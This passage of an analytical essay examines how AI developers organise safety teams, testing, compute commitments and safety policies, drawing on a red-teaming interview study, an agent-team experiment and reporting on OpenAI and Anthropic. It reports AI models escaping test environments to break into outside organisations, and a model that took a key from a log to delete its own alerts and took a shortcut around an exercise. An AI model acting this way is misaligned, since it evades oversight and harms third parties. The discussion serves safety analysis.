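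A separate team can also be responsible for the model's overall risk. Someone whose only job is to judge the whole model has a reason to check whether the refusals and the monitor fail on the same requests. A biology specialist on one team and a monitoring engineer on another might not check this, because they may never meet.

Staff who work inside the research groups can notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. They see the unfinished model, the training data and the code, and they know which shortcuts the researchers took. A separate team may first see a model a few weeks before launch, after others have made most of the important choices. Chen made this argument for the July merger. He said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part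 of company reorganization*.

Interviews with people who test AI systems for a living give some support to both positions. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, while a "blue team" defends and repairs it. The participants worked at technology companies, specialist testing firms, universities and government projects. The researchers recruited them through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, and through referrals from other participants. Two of the researchers independently labelled passages in the transcripts, discussed their disagreements, and grouped the 266 labels into themes.

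Eleven participants complained that red teaming started only after the software was finished, and in four cases it came just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive repairs, so managers have a reason not to want one. One tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the blue team win. Another said his team paused the sensors of an AI weather service, and the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

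Ren and colleagues also describe a culture of doing the minimum, which they call "mediocracy". One participant checked whether a social media bot would use words from a list of banned terms, and his team discussed nothing beyond its assigned words. An outside expert on a government project worked from a list of four to five thousand such terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company did not want to be the worst in the industry on safety but was content to be second worst, because regulators would probably target another company and more safety would make the product less pleasant to use.

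The third theme, inertia, is the study's strongest point against embedding. Testers who worked closely with developers knew how the model had been trained, and one participant said this led testers to look for flaws in predictable places. Familiarity made them less creative, and they could miss attacks that an outsider would try first. Inertia also came from managers, one of whom told testers to skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed it.

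Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. Their findings on late testing support this, but the finding on inertia suggests that a company should also bring in people who did not help build the model. A red team's power matters as well as its place in the organization. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. A new reporting line probably would not have helped the interns much.

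The study is limited as evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample is small, participants recruited one another, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Much of their work concerned offensive or forbidden content, and the interviewers relied on what participants told them. Five were university researchers, who face less pressure to launch a product. The interviews can show how resistance to testing arises in a company, but not how common it is at the companies that build frontier models.

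OpenAI's history suggests that authority matters too. After Mądry's reassignment, a former senior employee told Obsolete that he had at one point been the only person there with a safety role "who was empowered at all". Without authority, a separate team can't make anyone read its reports, and an embedded researcher may see a mistake happening but be unable to stop it.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

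Researchers can't easily assign a hundred companies to different management structures and compare the results, but they can do something similar with AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In a November 2026 experiment, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, and varied who was responsible for safety.

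In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on records from 100 other synthetic patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases, and their business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

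The agents knew both goals but could not meet both, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. To catch 95% of 28 cases, the program has to treat at least 27 patients. Treatment alone then costs $108,000, or $1,080 for each of the 100 patients.

In a typical team, one manager divided the project into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not talk to each other. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, repeating the task about 30 times for each combination of model and team structure. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

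Srinivasan and colleagues then tried ways to close the gap. They had agents review each other's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems, and they gave teams a group chat. In one version, they told every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it found. None of these changes worked reliably. The last result suggests that making safety everyone's job may not be enough, at least for agents, because each agent could still leave the job to the others.

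A designated safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole program, and that agent could change any file, including the other programmers' work. Across the five models, teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. In another version, the manager began by writing a document with safety requirements for the whole system. The document alone raised the share by 15 points, and the lead and document together raised it by 32.

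The safety lead and the document seem to have helped in different ways. The researchers had a Claude model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it missed sick patients, and whether any had tried to fix this. Ordinary teams did all three less often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, adding a safety lead brought testing and fixing back to about the single-agent level, but adding the document did not.

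A statistical comparison across all the models supports this. Once the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the safety lead's advantage shrank from 26 points to 6, while the document's fell only from 15.2 to 14.4. The document seems to have raised the score by making agents more cautious in their own pieces of the program, since nobody tested the whole program more often. The researchers assigned the team structures at random, so they can say that the structures caused the differences in scores. The explanation for those differences is less certain because the researchers did not control whether agents tested the program.

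Results were weaker on another task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, since many popular articles were misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model. A safety lead alone added only about 1.5 points on average, too little to distinguish from chance. The document added about 5 points, and the two together added about 8. Testing and fixing did not clearly explain the differences on this task. In a further set of tasks, Opus 4.1 teams wrote proposals for consulting clients, and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethical quality of their work above a single agent's.

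The sepsis result is weak evidence that companies should appoint one person with authority over the whole product, or that a policy document is unlikely to produce more testing, because it comes from AI agents rather than people. All the agents in a team were copies of one model, so they shared the same blind spots, whereas human colleagues differ in training and temperament. Developers also train models to follow instructions closely, so an agent that stays within its assigned piece may be doing what it was trained to do.

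The agents also had no bonuses, shares or careers to protect, and nobody could punish a safety lead for rewriting a colleague's file. A human safety lead would find it harder to do that a week before launch. The team could not postpone the release or ask for a larger budget, which are often the best options in a real company. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and all five models are Anthropic's. The experiment is better evidence about how to organise teams of AI agents, which developers increasingly use for their own work. For human teams, it offers a hypothesis that a company could test.

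### Who was responsible for the test environment

To test for a dangerous capability such as hacking, someone has to build computers for the model to attack, keep them isolated from everyone else's, run the model and watch what it does. Whether a developer does all of this itself or hires a contractor for some of it, there may be nobody responsible for the test environment as a whole.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made unowned risks a practical concern. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Calcalist describes them as models that OpenAI itself was testing. If so, OpenAI was responsible for the run, whoever had built the environment. But the company is large enough that the testers who chose the exercise, the engineers who ran the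 computers and the security staff who watched the network could each have thought that containment was someone else's job.

The incident also coincided with the change of management. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and *Wired* had reported on 10 July that the safety teams' boss was being replaced. The timing doesn't show that the reorganisation played any part, but it would have made it harder than usual for anyone at OpenAI to know which safety manager to call that weekend.

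Calcalist also mentions reports of similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). "Misconfigured" places the fault in the test set-up, but we can't tell from the word alone whether the developer or a contractor made the mistake, or whose job it was to catch it.

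There are good reasons to hold the developer responsible even when a contractor builds the environment. The developer knows most about what its model can do, decides when to run it, and can switch it off. A contractor may have designed the environment for last year's weaker models without knowing that the new one is far better at finding a way out. However, the contractor may be the only one who can inspect the settings on its own computers, and it has less reason to check them carefully if the developer takes all the blame.

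A contract can divide legal liability between the developer and the contractor, but it doesn't ensure that either of them checks the environment before a test. A particular danger is that each group can do a defensible job while nobody confirms that the model can't reach a stranger's computer. The contractor delivers the environment that the developer ordered, the developer's testers concentrate on getting a realistic score, and its security staff guard the company's own network. One remedy is for a named employee of the developer to approve the environment before each run, with access to the contractor's settings and the power to refuse.

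California placed the responsibility on the developer when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the figure of 80 is accurate, one badly built environment or one careless contractor could hardly explain it, and OpenAI would have to say whose job it was to prevent more incidents after the first few.

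## When a safety commitment works as a side payment

Departments that want different things from a launch still have to build and sell the same model. When managers can't get them to agree, they can give the unhappy group a side payment, meaning something it values, and otherwise carry on as planned. A side payment may be money, staff, computing power or a promise about policy. For example, researchers who worry about a launch might get a bigger budget or a published safety rule, and the launch goes ahead on the original date.

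### The firm as a coalition

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March applied this idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They thought that only individuals have goals, and they described a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others. The firm's apparent goal is a compromise between these groups, which often accept a result that is good enough for each of them. Economists at the time usually treated a firm as a single profit-maximising decision-maker with perfect information.

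A manufacturer's sales staff might want full warehouses so they can deliver at once, while its finance staff want empty ones because stock ties up money. The firm can fill the warehouses before Christmas and run them down in January, so each group gets its way part of the time and the firm doesn't have to decide who is right. Side payments also make a disagreement bearable without ending it. In a 1962 essay, March described the executive as a political broker who cannot resolve conflict simply by paying the participants.

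Cyert and March used the word "slack" for the difference between a firm's total resources and the payments it must make to keep its members. A firm has slack if it pays higher wages than it needs to keep its workers, or higher dividends than it needs to keep its shareholders. These extras grow in good years, and cutting them in bad years helps the firm survive without losing members. A group that the firm could easily do without gets little except slack, so its share shrinks first.

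Slack also has competing uses. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* combines Cyert and March's theory with that of Edith Penrose, an economist who saw a firm's unused resources as a reason for it to expand. An AI developer with idle chips can lend them to its safety researchers or use them to train a bigger model.

### What the theory predicts for an AI developer

The groups with the most influence at an AI developer are probably those that build and sell models, because customers and investors pay for their work. If Cyert and March are right, safety staff will mostly get things that these groups don't mind giving them. A company might readily hire more alignment researchers, let them publish, and pay for a conference, but it would be much less willing to let them hold back a product that is ready to sell.

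Promises about the future, such as a promise of compute for next year, should be especially popular because the people who make them don't yet have to give anything up. Vague wording helps too. A product manager and a safety tester can both accept a rule that the company will "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because each can expect to win the later argument about what that means.

The theory also predicts that the payments will shrink when a strong rival appears and the company needs all its chips for its main product. They should also shrink when safety staff lose bargaining power, for instance because their best-known colleague has left or the company can easily replace them. The payments can shrink for either reason even if no one thinks less of the safety work itself.

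These predictions apply differently to research and evaluation. An alignment team can do useful work with compute alone, but an evaluation can change a release only if the company is willing to accept a delay. A company that behaves as Cyert and March describe could therefore fund safety research generously and still run no substantive evaluation.

### An argument on LessWrong

In 2026, people who follow AI safety debated a version of this argument on LessWrong, an online forum. Thane Ruthenis argued that safety projects, internal rules and public promises at AI developers survive only while they require little sacrifice. In this view, a company weakens or drops any that seriously threaten its power or its ability to build better models.

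In Ruthenis's account, many employees, and perhaps some leaders, sincerely believe they work for a responsible company. Some of their projects are expensive in absolute terms, and some make no commercial sense. The company tolerates these projects because they cost little compared with the rest of its spending. Staff who can't accept its reasons for dropping a project eventually leave.

It is hard to test whether a safety commitment works as a side payment. Ruthenis asked for a case from the previous four years in which a company did something for safety at a meaningful cost to itself, without a predictable benefit to its publicity, fundraising or products. Almost any act of restraint that the public hears about brings some good publicity, so the second condition excludes most of the cases outsiders could know about. The meaning of "cheap" can also shift if critics apply the word only after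 a project has survived. A fair test would estimate the cost beforehand and then check whether the company incurred it.

The user leogao, who defended doing safety work inside an AI lab, broadly agreed that it can't interfere too much with capabilities work, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In leogao's view, capabilities teams mind delay most, because they need to finish one step before they can start the next. They hate it when a safety review pushes back their release date. They mind much less if the company gives 5% of its compute to alignment research, and less still if it hires a good safety team that works out of their way. Since 5% of a large developer's compute is a huge amount, both sides can benefit.

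A third commenter objected that if safety staff never slow a release, the company is only using a small share of its resources to protect its public image. leogao replied that a trade can benefit both sides without either giving up what it values most. The capability teams lose a little speed, the alignment teams gain researchers and chips, and the company gets some good publicity.

leogao's reply seems right as a description of the bargain inside the company. But the people whom a dangerous model could harm have no part in that bargain. They benefit only if the research makes models safer, and they may be worse off if the bargain leaves nobody free to stop a bad launch. leogao accepted part of this by making the argument conditional on the alignment teams doing good work, which is hard.

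The objection that safety spending shields a company from criticism holds only if regulators, journalists or customers would otherwise have demanded more. If they wouldn't have, the company has funded some research without displacing any testing. A legislator who drops a proposal for compulsory testing after hearing about a company's alignment team might be evidence of such a shield.

### What compute and delay cost

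A simple calculation helps check leogao's claim that compute is cheap and delay is expensive. All its inputs are assumptions, including the relationship between compute and progress.

Suppose a company releases a new model every 26 weeks, and the speed of its progress grows with the square root of its compute, so four times the compute makes it twice as fast. If the company gives 5% of its compute to safety research, the capability teams keep 95% and work at √0.95, or about 97.5%, of their former speed. The same progress then takes them about 26.7 weeks, a delay of 0.7 weeks. If they give up 20%, they work at about 89% of their former speed, and the delay is about 3 weeks. A two-week review before launch delays the launch by 2 weeks if everyone has to wait for it.

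The square root is only a guess, so the table repeats the calculation with other exponents. If the company loses half its compute, an exponent of 1 halves its speed, while an exponent of 0.25 leaves it working at 84% of its former speed.

| Exponent | Cost of giving up 5% of compute | Cost of giving up 20% of compute | Share of compute that costs as much as a two-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 26% |
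| 0.5 (square root) | 0.7 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 14% |
| 1 | 1.4 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 7% |

Giving up 5% of compute sets capability teams back less than the review does in every row, which supports leogao's example. Giving up 20% sets them back more than the review delay they complain about, unless compute matters very little.

The calculation may also overstate what a company loses by waiting for a review. Researchers can start on the next model while testers examine the finished one, so the review delays the launch by two weeks without delaying the research. The company loses two weeks of sales, and perhaps its lead over a rival.

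Managers can plan around a fixed share of compute much more easily than around a safety review, because nobody knows at the start how long a review will take. Suppose a review takes 2 weeks, with a one-in-ten chance that the testers find a problem that takes another 12 weeks to fix. The expected delay is 3.2 weeks, but in the bad case it is 14. This uncertainty may explain managers' preference for committing compute better than the average delay does. The preference is also a problem for safety, because a review that can never take longer than planned leaves no time for a long repair.

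### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team and publicly promised it 20% of the company's "then-available" computing resources (Fortune, 2024). According to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never delivered this. The company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models.

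These sources were anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may well take its side. But six people gave the same account, and OpenAI could refute it by publishing how much compute the team received.

The phrase "then-available" ties the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company pledges 20 of its 100 units of compute and has 400 units two years later, it owes only 5% of the new total. OpenAI's promise would have become easier to keep as the company bought more chips. That makes expense a weaker excuse for breaking it, though a company can be short of chips in a given month even while its total is growing.

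The pledge fits the side-payment account well. It was very valuable to researchers who cared about alignment, and it took no resources from other teams on the day it was announced. When the Superalignment team asked for the chips, other teams would have had to go without them, and the leadership refused.

Cyert and March's theory offers two possible explanations for the refusals. Chips may have been scarce, which would have reduced slack, or the team may have lost influence. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, had sat on the board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days. leogao attributes the broken pledge to this crisis. The dates of the refusals would help to decide between the two explanations, since the crisis can't explain any refusals that came before it.

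leogao also thinks the pledge was a mistake from OpenAI's own point of view, because breaking it did more harm to the company's reputation than making it had done good. A selfish but rational company would have promised less, or nothing, or would have kept its word. If that's right, the episode supports Cyert and March better than it supports Ruthenis. A company that skilfully pursued power wouldn't have handled the pledge so badly. A coalition might, because the people who announce a promise and the people who later hand out the chips want different things.

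### OpenAI's compute in 2026

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. OpenAI then moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those not working on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. One person familiar with the company's research ambitions said work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political".

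Cyert and March would expect a company to behave this way when its slack shrinks. Chen, the research chief, rejected the description and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be accurate if most of that research concerned language models. The complaints came largely from people who worked on video, images and other projects outside language models. They show how OpenAI rationed compute under pressure, but they aren't evidence that safety research lost any.

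In August 2026 OpenAI moved compute towards safety, although competition hadn't eased. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the newsletter The Deep View, Altman told Heath that OpenAI had redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring. "Significant" could mean a few per cent or a fifth, so this shift is hard to compare with the 2023 pledge.

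The slowdown from the new monitoring is easier to estimate. OpenAI now uses more AI models to watch other models during training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, estimates that this adds about a fifth to the compute for the work it covers. Under the table's square-root assumption, a company that monitored all its work this way would lose about 2.5 weeks in every 26, and one that monitored half would lose about 1.3 weeks. Both are more than the 0.7 weeks for leogao's 5%. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks.

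OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making these changes (Fortune, 2026). Outside experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.2% of the nearly $7 billion OpenAI recently spent buying back its own shares. The lost training time and permanent overhead probably cost much more than the investigation.

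Ruthenis's argument predates these events and does not fit them easily. OpenAI gave up time and compute, and Constantin notes that Anthropic saw no need to pause, so OpenAI couldn't count on its rival losing the same weeks. But another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. Monitoring that prevents such a break-in protects the whole business, including the people who sell the models, so it looks more like an ordinary cost of production than a payment to keep safety researchers happy.

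OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had shown how urgent they were. Altman told Heath that the decision came from a wider pattern of the most powerful models advancing faster than expected and showing "various degrees of misalignment". If OpenAI would have made the same changes without a public incident, that would count more heavily against Ruthenis. Plans for the monitoring system dated before July 2026 would be good evidence of this.

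Since then, OpenAI's leaders have promised more. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", according to a forum post of his *An Alien Mind*. Sam Altman told Fortune he would be happy to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", according to Mint's summary of the interview, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. OpenAI gives up nothing by making these statements until somebody acts on them. "As needed" also leaves OpenAI to judge when the need has arisen, and investors can't tell from Altman's promise what test result would trigger it.

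### Competition between companies

Cyert and March's theory concerns bargaining inside a firm, but competition from rivals partly determines how much slack there is to bargain over. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University modelled this in a 2026 working paper. In their model, several firms race to build AGI, and each divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

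If more firms split the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* calls this a collective-action problem, in which every firm might prefer a slower race but none can easily slow down alone.

When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 10 points by winning if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 20 points if there is one, no matter who caused it. AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A firm that was sure to win would expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 points, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

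But four other firms are already racing, and one of them will succeed. If the fifth stays out, it still faces the risk of catastrophe, and its expected payoff is −12. If it joins without changing that risk, it has a one-in-five chance of the prize, and its expected payoff is −12 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 10, or −11.2. Joining is slightly better, so it joins. The same reasoning applies to each of the others.

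In the Chicago model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They lower the risk if there are few enough competitors, but raise it if there are more. This complicates the prediction about slack from Cyert and March's theory, which suggests that a richer company will spend more on safety because it has more to spare. A large new investment could therefore make an AI developer's safety team bigger and the race more dangerous at the same time.

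A firm can sometimes make every firm better off by committing to go slower, because rivals that believe the commitment feel less pressure and slow down too. Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling could have this effect, but only if Anthropic and Google think OpenAI would keep it. The broken pledge of 2023 is a reason to doubt that, though the pause in August is some evidence for it.

The results follow from the model's assumptions, especially that being first is enormously valuable. The model doesn't measure how real companies divide their resources, and it treats each firm as a single decision-maker, which Cyert and March objected to. The two theories are still compatible. Competition may determine how much a company can spare for safety, and bargaining inside the company may determine whether safety staff receive it as chips, salaries or time.

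### What would count against the side-payment account

The side-payment account is useful only if some evidence could count against it. It would be seriously weakened if companies regularly gave safety staff what the rest of the company values most. The clearest case would be a company delaying a profitable model for a long time because of an internal test result, with no public incident forcing the decision. Anthropic's delay and its transfers of staff to safety work may be evidence of this kind, and the delay is probably the stronger of the two.

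Budgets would also be informative. If a company protected its safety team's compute during a shortage while cutting its main product's share, slack could hardly explain the allocation. Nor could it easily explain a team keeping its compute after its most influential members had left. A large safety budget when resources are plentiful is much weaker evidence, since the theory predicts that too.

A rule can be evidence against the side-payment account before anyone uses it, if it gives safety staff real power to stop a launch and the company can't easily take that power back. Ordinary promises in safety frameworks don't meet this standard, because the company can rewrite them.

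One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested another test: whether a company supports laws that would bind it to its own voluntary commitments. This test is weaker than it looks because, in the Chicago model, a firm can support regulation out of self-interest. As Bueno de Mesquita points out, common rules also slow down its rivals. OpenAI's call in November 2026 for all the leading developers to show adequate safeguards fits self-interest as well as it fits real concern. A company's support for a law that would hold it back more than its rivals would be more convincing.

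Even if most safety spending is a side payment, the research it funds can be good. A company's reason for funding a method to detect deception in a model doesn't affect whether the method works, and other researchers can check it if the company publishes enough detail. Five per cent of a leading developer's compute may allow experiments that few universities could afford. Some of this research also makes models more reliable and easier to sell, so capability teams have their own reasons to want it.

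Safety staff could also ask for things the company can easily give, and use them to get some of the benefit of things it is more reluctant to give. For example, they could ask for copies of a model every few weeks during training, and enough compute to test each one. In the worked example, such testing might use 5% of the compute and add 0.7 weeks to the schedule. If it covered most of a two-week review before the model was finished, the launch might slip by only a few days, and testers would find serious problems while the company still had time to fix them. The company would still need someone who could stop the launch if the last copy failed.

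## How an evaluation becomes a routine

Safety staff who obtain compute or a published testing rule still have to get useful results from it. A company can keep running tests, filing reports and holding review meetings long after the results have stopped affecting its launches. Organisation theorists call this decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work, or between following the policy and achieving its purpose.

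### Policy without practice, and practice without effect

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their rules and departments because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. A school with certified teachers and an official timetable looks right to parents and inspectors, who then trust and fund it. But following every rule strictly can get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the rules on paper, lets staff work as they see fit and avoids close inspection. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of rules from practice decoupling. The organisation may also start to count activity instead of results. A hospital can report how many patients it treated more easily than how many it cured.

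Later researchers divided decoupling into two kinds. In the first, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In the second, it carries out the policy in good faith, but the work doesn't achieve its purpose. Ren and colleagues apply both ideas to red teaming. They argue that companies have a reason not to carry out their testing policies, since bad findings could hurt their reputation. Where red teaming takes place, it can become a formality that costs money without uncovering risks.

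An AI developer can fail to follow its policy by promising a biology test and never running it. The invented company did test its model, but the model was refusing most of the questions, so the test didn't serve its purpose. This second failure is harder to spot because the staff have done real work and have the records to prove it.

Ren and colleagues note that when nobody can tell whether a practice achieves its purpose, organisations tend to build more elaborate procedures and reform them repeatedly. Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, which could reflect this pattern or a company learning quickly. To know which, one would need to check whether each revision made the tests better at finding danger.

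### Too little time

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

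The rarer a failure is, the more likely a short test is to miss it. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs. The chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 95% for 300 runs but about 63% for 100 runs, so more than a third of 100-run tests would find no failures. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure for other rates.

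| How often the failure occurs | 16 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 56% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% of runs | 15% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% of runs | 2% | 10% | 26% |

In one test of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, testers had the model attack imitation computer networks. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, they gave it 16 attempts at each exercise and counted a pass if it succeeded once. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly reveal an attack that works one time in five. They will usually miss one that works one time in a hundred, and a determined criminal may try far more than 16 times.

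Test results without failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. After 100 runs without a failure, testers still can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3% at the 95% confidence level. At a 3% rate, a million uses by customers would produce 30,000 failures.

OpenAI's point about automation is fair for running the tests, since a developer with enough chips can do 300 runs at once. But people still have to design the tests and work out what happened in them. In one of the network exercises, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to avoid triggering alerts. It triggered too many, then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. In another, it recovered a password from system logs instead of attacking the faulty encryption that the exercise was about.

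The testers noticed both shortcuts when they analysed the runs, so they closed the loopholes and tested again. The model then failed the first exercise and passed the second in the intended way. A team with only two days might have recorded two passes without learning how the model got them.

Frequent deadlines, like a rushed launch, can make testing less thorough. Anthropic concluded that its original three-month testing schedule had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods.

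Some questions take longer to answer than release schedules allow. Anthropic supported a large trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biology in a real laboratory. Anthropic says the results are still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### Pressure on judgement

Even when there is enough time, somebody has to decide what the results mean, and that person may know how each answer would affect the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and then led the work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He has described how the previous version affected judgement inside the company.

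People at Anthropic generally took that version to mean that the company would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers once the models reached certain abilities in weapons development or AI research. Its leaders thought the models had a reasonable chance of reaching these abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing the company just as much in some other way. So a finding that a model had reached these abilities could have been extremely damaging.

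Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, and similar pressure to declare that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want the company to keep working under that pressure. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats his account as the most revealing evidence of why companies weaken their promises. Her article reports the findings of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and wants stricter rules.

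Such pressure could bias an estimate without anyone lying. Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company has decided to act whenever the chance is above 20%. Few people will object if acting means adding a filter to the product, but many will look for flaws in the estimate if it means a year without a new model. They only need to bring the estimate down to 20%. Each objection may be sound, but the final estimate will still be biased because nobody has looked equally hard for reasons to raise it.

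Anthropic's record fits this pattern to some extent. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It had no proof that the risk was high, and still had none nine months later. It therefore acted on uncertain evidence when, by its own account, the protections imposed a reasonable burden. The pressure Karnofsky describes concerned a response that the company could hardly sustain.

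On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company acknowledged that crossing the threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Outsiders could examine the report, though they could not repeat the company's judgement about the threshold.

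Readers can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give Karnofsky's own verdict. He had spent about a year promoting the change he was arguing for, and a story about harmful pressure helps that argument. But employees rarely volunteer that their company had a strong motive to misjudge its own products, so his claim about the pressure is more credible than his claim that nobody gave in to it. Outsiders would need to see the internal discussions to check the second claim.

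A test is pointless if a bad result changes nothing, but if Karnofsky is right, a very severe consequence gives people a motive to avoid finding a bad result. Someone who doesn't lose anything from the pause would be in a better position to decide.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. Anthropic removed this severe consequence on 24 February 2026, and version 3.0 of the policy has no general requirement to pause.

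Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear moment when it could tell governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. But in biology, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, and the results aren't enough to show whether the risk is low or high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stronger protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that no company could currently meet RAND's highest security standard and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

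The new policy text also argues that if one developer pauses to install protections while others carry on without them, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* more bluntly that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

This argument is plausible, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals could use it to justify almost any release. It also depends on how much good the company does by staying at the frontier, which the company has to judge for itself. GovAI points out that by the same logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since only common rules would solve the problem Anthropic describes.

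Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have moved governments to act. He thinks there may be a long period in which nobody can show that the risk is low or convince the public that it is high. A company that paused during this period might only seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a pause to alert the public could be the best option in some future situation, but he didn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

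The pledge had always allowed exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

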